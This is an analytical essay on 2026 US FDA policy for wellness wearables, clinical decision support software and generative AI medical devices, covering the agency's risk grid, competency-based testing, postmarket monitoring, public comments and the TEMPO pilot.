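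The best argument for the change is more about fairness than speed. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, small and cautious companies used to ask the FDA about products much like those the big technology companies were already selling. The agency would tell them their products were devices because they measured something physiological. Companies that asked were therefore worse off than those that went ahead without asking. Written rules that apply to everyone are an improvement on that.

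Some doctors welcomed the reduced oversight. "We don't need the federal government to be regulating fitness trackers," Jorge Nieva told Pratt. The term "fitness tracker" now covers both step counters, which few people would want the government to regulate, and wristbands that measure blood pressure. Whether to regulate the wristbands is a harder question, because one could tell a man with hypertension that his blood pressure is fine.

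Makary seemed to recognize the danger. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* quotes him saying that people shouldn't change their medicines because of "just a screening tool or an estimate of a physiologic parameter". The advice was sensible, but "screening tool" was an unfortunate choice of words, because under the guidance he was announcing, a product with a stated purpose of screening for a disease doesn't qualify as a wellness product.

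Gonzalez and Newberger's worry about unvalidated risk scores carries some weight because their law firm, Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, advises companies on FDA rules. They asked whether the agency had "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety". In the January documents, the FDA explained the new limits of its oversight at some length but gave no evidence that patients would be as safe as before.

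Other critics worried about the effect on medical practice. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), written for clinicians, called the guidance "less a technical tweak than a philosophical shift" and criticized the agency for avoiding the question of how language models should meet its transparency requirements. Awesome Capital's *Easing AI and Wearables Regulation Is a Risky Move* (2026), a blog's repost of an opinion piece, describes a frightened patient whose phone shows that an AI tool has labelled her symptoms "high risk", which influences her visit to the doctor even though the tool hasn't officially diagnosed anything.

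That scene is believable, and the doctor will have to spend part of a short appointment on it. But it is weak evidence against the January changes, because they created no new exemption for software that advises patients, and the same thing could have happened in December.

The decision-support guidance provoked less backlash than its predecessor, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. In 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a doctor, said that the 2022 version departed unacceptably from the Cures Act. He objected that the agency regulated too much, so the new version moved toward his position. He chaired the Senate health committee when the FDA loosened the guidance.

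Companies know at once when a rule blocks their products and have lawyers to complain, while a patient who gets a wrong risk score will probably never learn that the FDA would once have reviewed the software. The quieter reception therefore doesn't show that the new policy is safer.

Companies that have already paid for clearance may become the most determined critics. Arnold & Porter expects them to watch for new competitors that make similar claims without going through review. It also doubts that deregulation alone will make wearables much more popular, since it isn't known whether insurers will pay for them.

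### The guidance that disappeared

The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software at about the same time. Akin Gump lists the withdrawal with the January 6 changes, while Sheppard Mullin dates it to January 7.

The withdrawn document adopted principles from an international forum of device regulators and divided the evidence for a program into three parts. For the heart-risk calculator, a company would first show that its inputs, such as blood pressure, are associated with heart attacks. It would then show that the software correctly turns those inputs into the score. Finally, it would show that the score works as intended in the patients it is meant for. The last step matters because a formula can pass the first two and still be wrong for some patients, as the Framingham score was when it overestimated the British men's risk.

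techinhsr, in *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, a newsletter article, criticized the agency for removing the guidance with no press release, comment period or replacement. A few months later, the FDA asked the public what guidance would support the use of digital health technologies in clinical trials. The newsletter's author thought the agency had just deleted part of the answer.

The practical loss may be small, because the international forum still publishes the original. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, noted that the withdrawal seemed to fit the recent relaxation of digital health regulation. The timing was poor, though, because the FDA withdrew one of its few documents on validating health software in the same week that it made "validated" values a condition for selling a blood pressure wristband as a wellness product.

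The FDA may remove more guidances if it carries out Makary's plan to halve the number on software and digital health. According to a January 12 report in *Inside Health Policy*, which Arnold & Porter cites, he wanted the remaining ones to be "more clear, more concise, more modern and more consistent" but did not say which he would remove. Removing a redundant document would do no harm, but removing one that explains how to test software would deprive careful companies of advice without affecting careless ones.

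According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency's guidance priorities for 2026 also included a final policy on device changes that a company plans in advance, and new frameworks for evaluating how products perform in real use. The agency also intended to revise its policy on device software functions and mobile medical apps. That revision could matter more to the public than either January document, because the policy includes the old exemptions for symptom checkers. Makary's resignation makes all of these plans less certain.

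### What still restrains a product the FDA leaves alone

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false or unsupported advertising, and has done so against a product much like those in the wellness guidance. In 2014 Aura Labs began selling Instant Blood Pressure, an app that cost about $4 or $5. The user placed a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone to their chest. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that the app missed nearly four out of five people with high blood pressure. The FTC charged the company with falsely claiming that the app was as accurate as a cuff, and settled the case in December 2016.

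By then the app had been off the market for more than a year. The settlement included a judgment of about $600,000, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. People who relied on the app's readings had presumably made decisions based on them long before the settlement.

The FDA's wellness policy could make a similar case harder to bring. Aura got into trouble for comparing its app with a cuff, and a wellness company may not make that comparison. If the company shows 118/76 and says only that the number is for wellness, the FTC has a weaker case. The agency could still argue that a figure in the units doctors use implies some accuracy, and that the company had no evidence for it.

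State attorneys general can bring similar cases. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. To support that figure with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe hallucinations. The attorney general said the company's figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to explain its accuracy measures to customers.

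The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles physical defects in wearables, and companies must report hazards such as burns even if the FDA does not oversee their devices. In 2022 Fitbit recalled its Ionic smartwatch, which had sold about a million units in the United States, after overheating batteries burned dozens of people. In 2025 the company agreed to pay a $12.25 million penalty for failing to report the problem promptly.

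But the FDA explains in a footnote to the wellness guidance that medical devices are generally outside the CPSC's authority over consumer products, while under the wellness policy it declines to decide whether a low-risk product is a device. A wristband maker in trouble with the CPSC could therefore argue that its band is legally a device, even after telling customers that it isn't a medical product. The footnote leaves room to deal with this, since the FDA may consult the CPSC about jurisdiction and both agencies can have authority over some devices under other laws. These provisions do little to address wrong blood pressure readings, because the CPSC doesn't usually handle that kind of defect.

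The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers but generally not to a company that sells a wristband directly to its wearer. The FTC has filled part of that gap. In 2023 the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing health information with advertisers without telling users. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. It generally requires companies to get consent before they collect or share more health data than they need to provide their service, and it lets individuals sue.

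Finally, injured people can sue the maker. Arnold & Porter notes that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance mostly does not block lawsuits under state law, and in 2008 that premarket approval, the strictest kind of review, blocks many of them. A blood pressure band would normally need only clearance, so its maker could face much the same lawsuit whether or not the FDA had cleared it.

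Software makers have sometimes argued that their programs aren't "products" under liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected an early version of that argument and let product-liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Makers of health chatbots can't count on the argument, although the ruling didn't settle whether Character Technologies was liable and doesn't bind other courts.

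Proving the case would still be difficult. Suppose a woman has a stroke after a year of falsely normal blood pressure readings from her wristband. She would have to show that the readings were wrong, that she would otherwise have seen a doctor, and that treatment would probably have prevented the stroke. The company would point to the app's warning not to use the readings for medical decisions. Her best evidence might be the app's record of 365 normal readings, if a doctor had also measured her blood pressure that year.

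## The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI devices

Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, four months after he announced the two guidances, and Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer, became acting commissioner. The January policy stayed in effect after Makary left. In June the FDA relied on the wellness guidance to close the Whoop case, and on September 1 Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treated the decision-support guidance as current policy.

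On August 18, while Diamantas was still acting commissioner, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, and the agency took comments until October 19 under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. According to the agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also doesn't commit to any evidence requirements or say whether it has the legal power to do what it is considering.

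Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that many companies had expected draft guidance and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidances came years later. In the meantime, it made policy by deciding individual applications, and it may well do that again.

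The FDA has little precedent for generative AI devices. It has authorized more than 1,500 devices that include AI but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that includes a language model. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be counting different things, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's software as holding a conversation with the patient while following a fixed protocol underneath.

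### Independence and harm

The FDA is considering a grid for judging the risk of each function of a product. One axis, activity, is how independently the function acts. The other, consequences, is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
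- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. Among the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, though both only provide information. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

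Here is where three imaginary tools might go:

| Tool | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a heart ultrasound and describes for a cardiologist how well the heart pumps | Information that doesn't direct anyone | Moderate |
| Chatbot that tells people at home whether a headache needs an ambulance | Information that directs action | Severe |
| AI that renews prescriptions for a hay fever spray without a doctor | Fully autonomous action | Limited |

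Small changes to these tools would move them on the grid. If the third tool also renewed blood thinners, it would move to the riskiest corner. The ultrasound tool might move up the consequences axis if its maker sold it to family doctors, because the FDA asks whether generalists face more risk than specialists. The agency is also considering a higher position for measurement functions in general, since users often can't check where a number came from, whereas a cardiologist can look at the ultrasound and see that a description is wrong.

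The grid is less useful for comparing the headache chatbot with the hay fever tool, because each is higher on one axis and lower on the other. The chatbot intuitively seems more dangerous, although it only gives information and the hay fever tool acts alone. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would get, or how the regions relate to the existing Classes I, II and III.

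Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for device makers, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, independence stands in for probability, because a more independent tool has fewer people checking it. That is roughly right, but the probability of harm also depends on how many mistakes those people catch. Suppose 1% of a tool's decisions are wrong. If a supervising doctor catches four out of five mistakes, 0.2% of the tool's decisions are errors that reach patients. If she has learned to trust the tool and catches only one in five, the figure is 0.8%, which is nearly as bad as having no doctor check. The tool's position on the activity axis would be the same in both cases.

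### When information becomes advice

A company can't move its product along the activity axis just by choosing softer words. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it gets more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the output less directive.

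This test is much better than the one for wristbands, where deleting a word can change the legal status of a reading. It is also harder to apply, because a chatbot can move along the axis during a conversation. A man might first ask the headache chatbot what causes migraines and get a general answer. He then mentions that this headache came on within seconds and is the worst of his life, and by the fifth message the chatbot is telling him whether to call an ambulance. The FDA wants to assess such a product over realistic conversations, which seems like the only sensible approach.

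The agency also counts both too little and too much caution as errors. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to the emergency department would never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it would fill the department with people who only needed a painkiller. The FDA treats that as a harm, so a company couldn't get a perfect safety score by making its chatbot overly cautious.

### Testing software like a doctor

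The FDA proposes a "competency-based" evaluation for generative AI devices, "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, but the FDA argues that doctors aren't tested on every possible case either. A device would first be tested with something like an exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then in something like supervised practice, which it calls clinical confirmation.

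Innolitics lists ten elements that the exam could include. They fall into four groups:

| Group | What the FDA would test | How the headache chatbot might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty | It reassures the man with the sudden headache |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | It never asks whether he takes a blood thinner |
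| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and groups of patients | It gives worse advice to people who write in dialect |
| Agentic conduct, for devices that carry out tasks | Planning, noticing errors in other software, stopping for human approval | It tries to call an ambulance and doesn't notice that the call failed |

Not every device would need every element. Refusing too many legitimate questions would count as a failure, as would sounding confident when the medical evidence is disputed.

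The company would have to test the finished product, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model, often another company's, on which developers build products. This requirement is right because the same model can behave very differently once a company has added its own instructions, sources and limits. A hospital that buys a chatbot because its underlying model scored 100% on a medical exam doesn't know how well the chatbot will do.

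Another weakness of public exams, which the FDA mentions, is that models may have seen the questions during training. Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency asks whether independent organizations could keep secret test sets or run parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. Companies now mostly design their own tests and tend to choose ones they can pass.

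The FDA allows for a language model to grade the answers if it meets the same expectations of independence from the device's maker and the model's developer as a human expert. That would make large tests affordable. But two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same websites, in which case the grader would mark a wrong answer as right. Innolitics suggests having people check a sample of the grades, which would catch some of these errors.

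### Whether the tests would include real users

For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on real patients' past data.
2. Run it during live care but hide its output from everyone involved. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

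The FDA says it might not always need a prospective study. That is reasonable for the ultrasound tool. If cardiologists compare 500 of its descriptions with the scans and find almost no errors, a trial might not add much.

The headache chatbot's safety, by contrast, depends on what a frightened person types and what he does with the reply. Neither past data nor a shadow deployment, in which nobody sees the output, can test this. An actor can follow a script that leaves out an important symptom, but that doesn't test whether a real patient would go back to bed after reading the reply and die. In the Oxford experiment, people using language models did much worse than the same models did alone. A chatbot could have this problem and still pass the exam and several of the milder forms of confirmation. The FDA seems aware of this, because it notes that the right thing to study may sometimes be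 the human and the AI together, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Somebody then has to decide what score is good enough. The FDA mentions "a median clinician in practice" as one standard. Digital Health Insights considers this a conundrum because human clinicians don't face a strict limit on mistakes. The agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care people would get without it, which may be none.

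The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. Suppose specialists miss 2% of dangerous headaches, the median clinician misses 5%, and people deciding for themselves miss 30%. A chatbot that missed 10% would fail if compared with either group of doctors, but easily pass if compared with patients. Approving it might save lives if most of its users would otherwise have decided for themselves, but might lead to more deaths if they would otherwise have called a doctor. The company probably won't know what users would have done until people start using the chatbot.

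Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier problem of how to write requirements for software whose output varies and may keep changing. Device makers normally write down what a product must do and derive their pass marks from that. She also points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and wonders whether the new names will help.

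### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices if companies monitor them more closely once they are on the market. Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper and has been asking for it since 2024. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of the software in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product does, and it catches failures that nobody could have predicted. (Innolitics sells help with both.)

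However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to a patient. It also relies on the company to look hard for problems in a product that is earning money. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". This risk may be worth taking for a tool that describes ultrasounds to cardiologists, but it is much harder to accept for the headache chatbot, where one early failure could kill a patient.

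The agency describes three ways a company could monitor a device: rerunning its benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change. These would catch different problems. Suppose a model update triples the rate of wrong answers from 0.5% to 1.5%. On a test of 1,000 questions, mistakes would rise from about 5 to about 15, which the company should notice the same day. A clinician who reviewed 50 real conversations a month would go from finding one mistake every four months to finding three, and would need a long time to be sure that anything had changed. But a fixed test can miss problems that appear when the patients change. If the chatbot becomes popular with pregnant women and the test has no questions about pregnancy, only the clinician has a chance of catching its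 mistakes on the subject.

Updates are a particular problem because many device makers will rent their model from another company, which may change it without asking them. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such changes. It suggests that a predetermined change control plan, which gives a company advance permission for certain modifications, could cover some of these changes. Such a plan only works for changes the company can foresee.

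The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would confidentially give the agency details such as where the model's training data came from, how the model fails on medical questions and when the developer will announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA its recipe without telling the drug companies that buy the capsules. Unlike a capsule maker, which needs drug companies as customers, a big AI developer gets only a tiny part of its business from medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

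Lenz thinks the FDA's premarket ideas fit its existing processes but that the monitoring may need new legal authority from Congress. She adds that the agency has offered before, in guidance on other devices, to accept less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring, but that in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

### What the paper leaves alone

The FDA states that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". So the grid applies only to software that is already a device. A chatbot that meets all four criteria for decision support isn't a device, even if it would fall in a high-risk part of the grid. Arnold & Porter confirms that the paper doesn't change the January policy.

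That leaves out some of the products for which the FDA's ideas would be most useful. The January criteria treat all clinicians alike, while in the August paper the FDA considers whether the user knows enough about the subject to notice a mistake. Doctors often ask OpenEvidence about fields other than their own, which is the situation that concerns the FDA in the August paper. But if OpenEvidence's chatbot is non-device CDS, the agency can't act on that concern.

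The two documents also conflict on the heart-risk calculator. In January the FDA still held that a single risk score fails Criterion 3. In August it used a cardiovascular risk score as its example of information that doesn't direct anyone. If the score doesn't direct the doctor, it is hard to see why it should fail a criterion meant to protect the doctor's judgment. A developer challenging the January reading in court would certainly quote the August paper, though it isn't policy.

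Law firms disagree about how much the paper reveals about which products the FDA will regulate. Covington says it doesn't help developers determine whether their product is a device at all, which is the question many of them care about most. The FDA writes only that some or all of the generative tools now in use in health care "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". Wilson Sonsini agrees that the grid doesn't decide device status but thinks it probably hints at where the FDA will use enforcement discretion. Crowell & Moring tells companies that have classified their tools as unregulated to reconsider, especially if they make educational apps for patients or documentation software that also produces clinical content.

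Crowell & Moring's advice is prudent, but its reference to "new guidance" overstates the reason for it. Tools that were outside the device rules before the August paper remained outside them afterward. The better reason to reconsider is that the tool itself may have changed, since a single update can turn a note-taking program into one that suggests diagnoses.

For now, the boundary seems to be encouraging companies to build unregulated products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. A developer that could build either a chatbot that lists options for doctors or one that reads scans has an obvious reason to start with the first, since it is more likely to fall outside FDA regulation.

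### The comments

The FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place nearly identical products differently on the grid. It also wants the FDA to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) before using the grid. It warns that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. The January guidance supports that warning, since its treatment of single answers gives developers a reason to add unnecessary options.

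The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. Patients usually can't check the software's answers, and Congress limited the decision-support exclusion to clinicians for much the same reason. A tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is safer than one that changes a dose today, but a default that a company can rebut with evidence seems fair.

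It also objects to the word "competency" as implying that a system has general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. The distinction matters because a good exam score is stronger evidence of ability in a person than in a model. Shen and colleagues found that models that do well on tidy exam cases can do poorly on messier ones. A good doctor is less likely to have this problem.

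The word "competency" has also raised legal concerns. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA invites that question by modeling its tests on medical credentials. The objection resembles the "doctor, not device" argument in Utah and is no stronger, since calling the test an exam doesn't make the software a person. But a company that wanted to avoid federal review could use the agency's own analogy to support its case.

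Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telehealth group, asked for manufacturer accountability, change control plans and "sandboxes" run jointly by federal and state governments. A joint sandbox could solve a problem with the Doctronic pilot, in which Utah could waive only its own rules.

Device companies had mixed views in interviews with MedTech Dive. Elad Walach, who runs the radiology AI company Aidoc, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors. Both companies already deal with the FDA, so they have less to fear from regulation than a startup that has avoided it.

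Hospitals and patients care more about who does the monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked earlier about tracking AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, patients wanted stronger reporting, and device companies wanted no new requirements. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University's medical school, welcomed the new paper's focus on monitoring. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working and says "that's not always happening".

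Owens also considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. The paper covers only products that already count as devices, so it can't extend oversight to the rest.

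### A pilot that starts with patients

The FDA is still collecting opinions on whether to accept less evidence before sale, but it has already begun accepting less on a small scale through a pilot known as TEMPO. The agency announced the pilot on December 5, 2025, before the January guidances, according to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. The pilot covers digital health devices in general, some of which use generative AI.

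Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while it supplies its device through ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. To qualify, the manufacturer must have a base in the United States. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, must not present a potential for serious risk, and must aim to improve outcomes in one of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers for each area.

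It had chosen four by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*:

| Company | Product |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose programme with AI insights, partly to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS, AI-assisted prescription software for managing high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone |
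| SonderMind | Phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

Dexcom has both device and non-device products. In 2024 it added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives personal wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no FDA submission. Its pilot product is a device because, among other things, it helps to screen for a disease.

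The FDA uses enforcement discretion here, as it did for heart-risk calculators in January, but with far more conditions. Makers of those calculators can sell them to any hospital without FDA review or any reporting. For the pilot, the FDA suggests that applicants submit evidence of safety, a plan for collecting and reporting data on real patients, performance goals and a timetable for seeking normal authorization. They should also propose regular reports, perhaps every six months, on harms and newly discovered risks. Participants can't use the pilot to sell the device outside ACCESS.

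Patients in the pilot give up some protection in return for early access. The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, which normally apply when a company tests an unapproved device on people. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

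Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short summary of news coverage, reports critics' objection that the companies largely define their own safety limits, including which patients shouldn't use the product. The FDA's entry for Dexcom lists no such patients. The criticism is only partly fair, since the agency considers risks to patients before it selects a company. But Limbic's voice agent will be hard to keep within any limits. For example, a patient who calls about her anxiety may say during the call that she wants to die, and the clinician supervising her treatment may not hear about it until later.

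The FDA may also learn less about benefit from the data than it hopes. The agency asks for performance goals, but it doesn't list a comparison group among the information it wants. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many of them would get better anyway. Suppose Limbic aims for 40% of its patients to recover and meets that goal, but 35% would have recovered without its voice agent. The agent would then have helped only one in eight of the patients who recovered, but the company's results would look the same as if it had helped them all.
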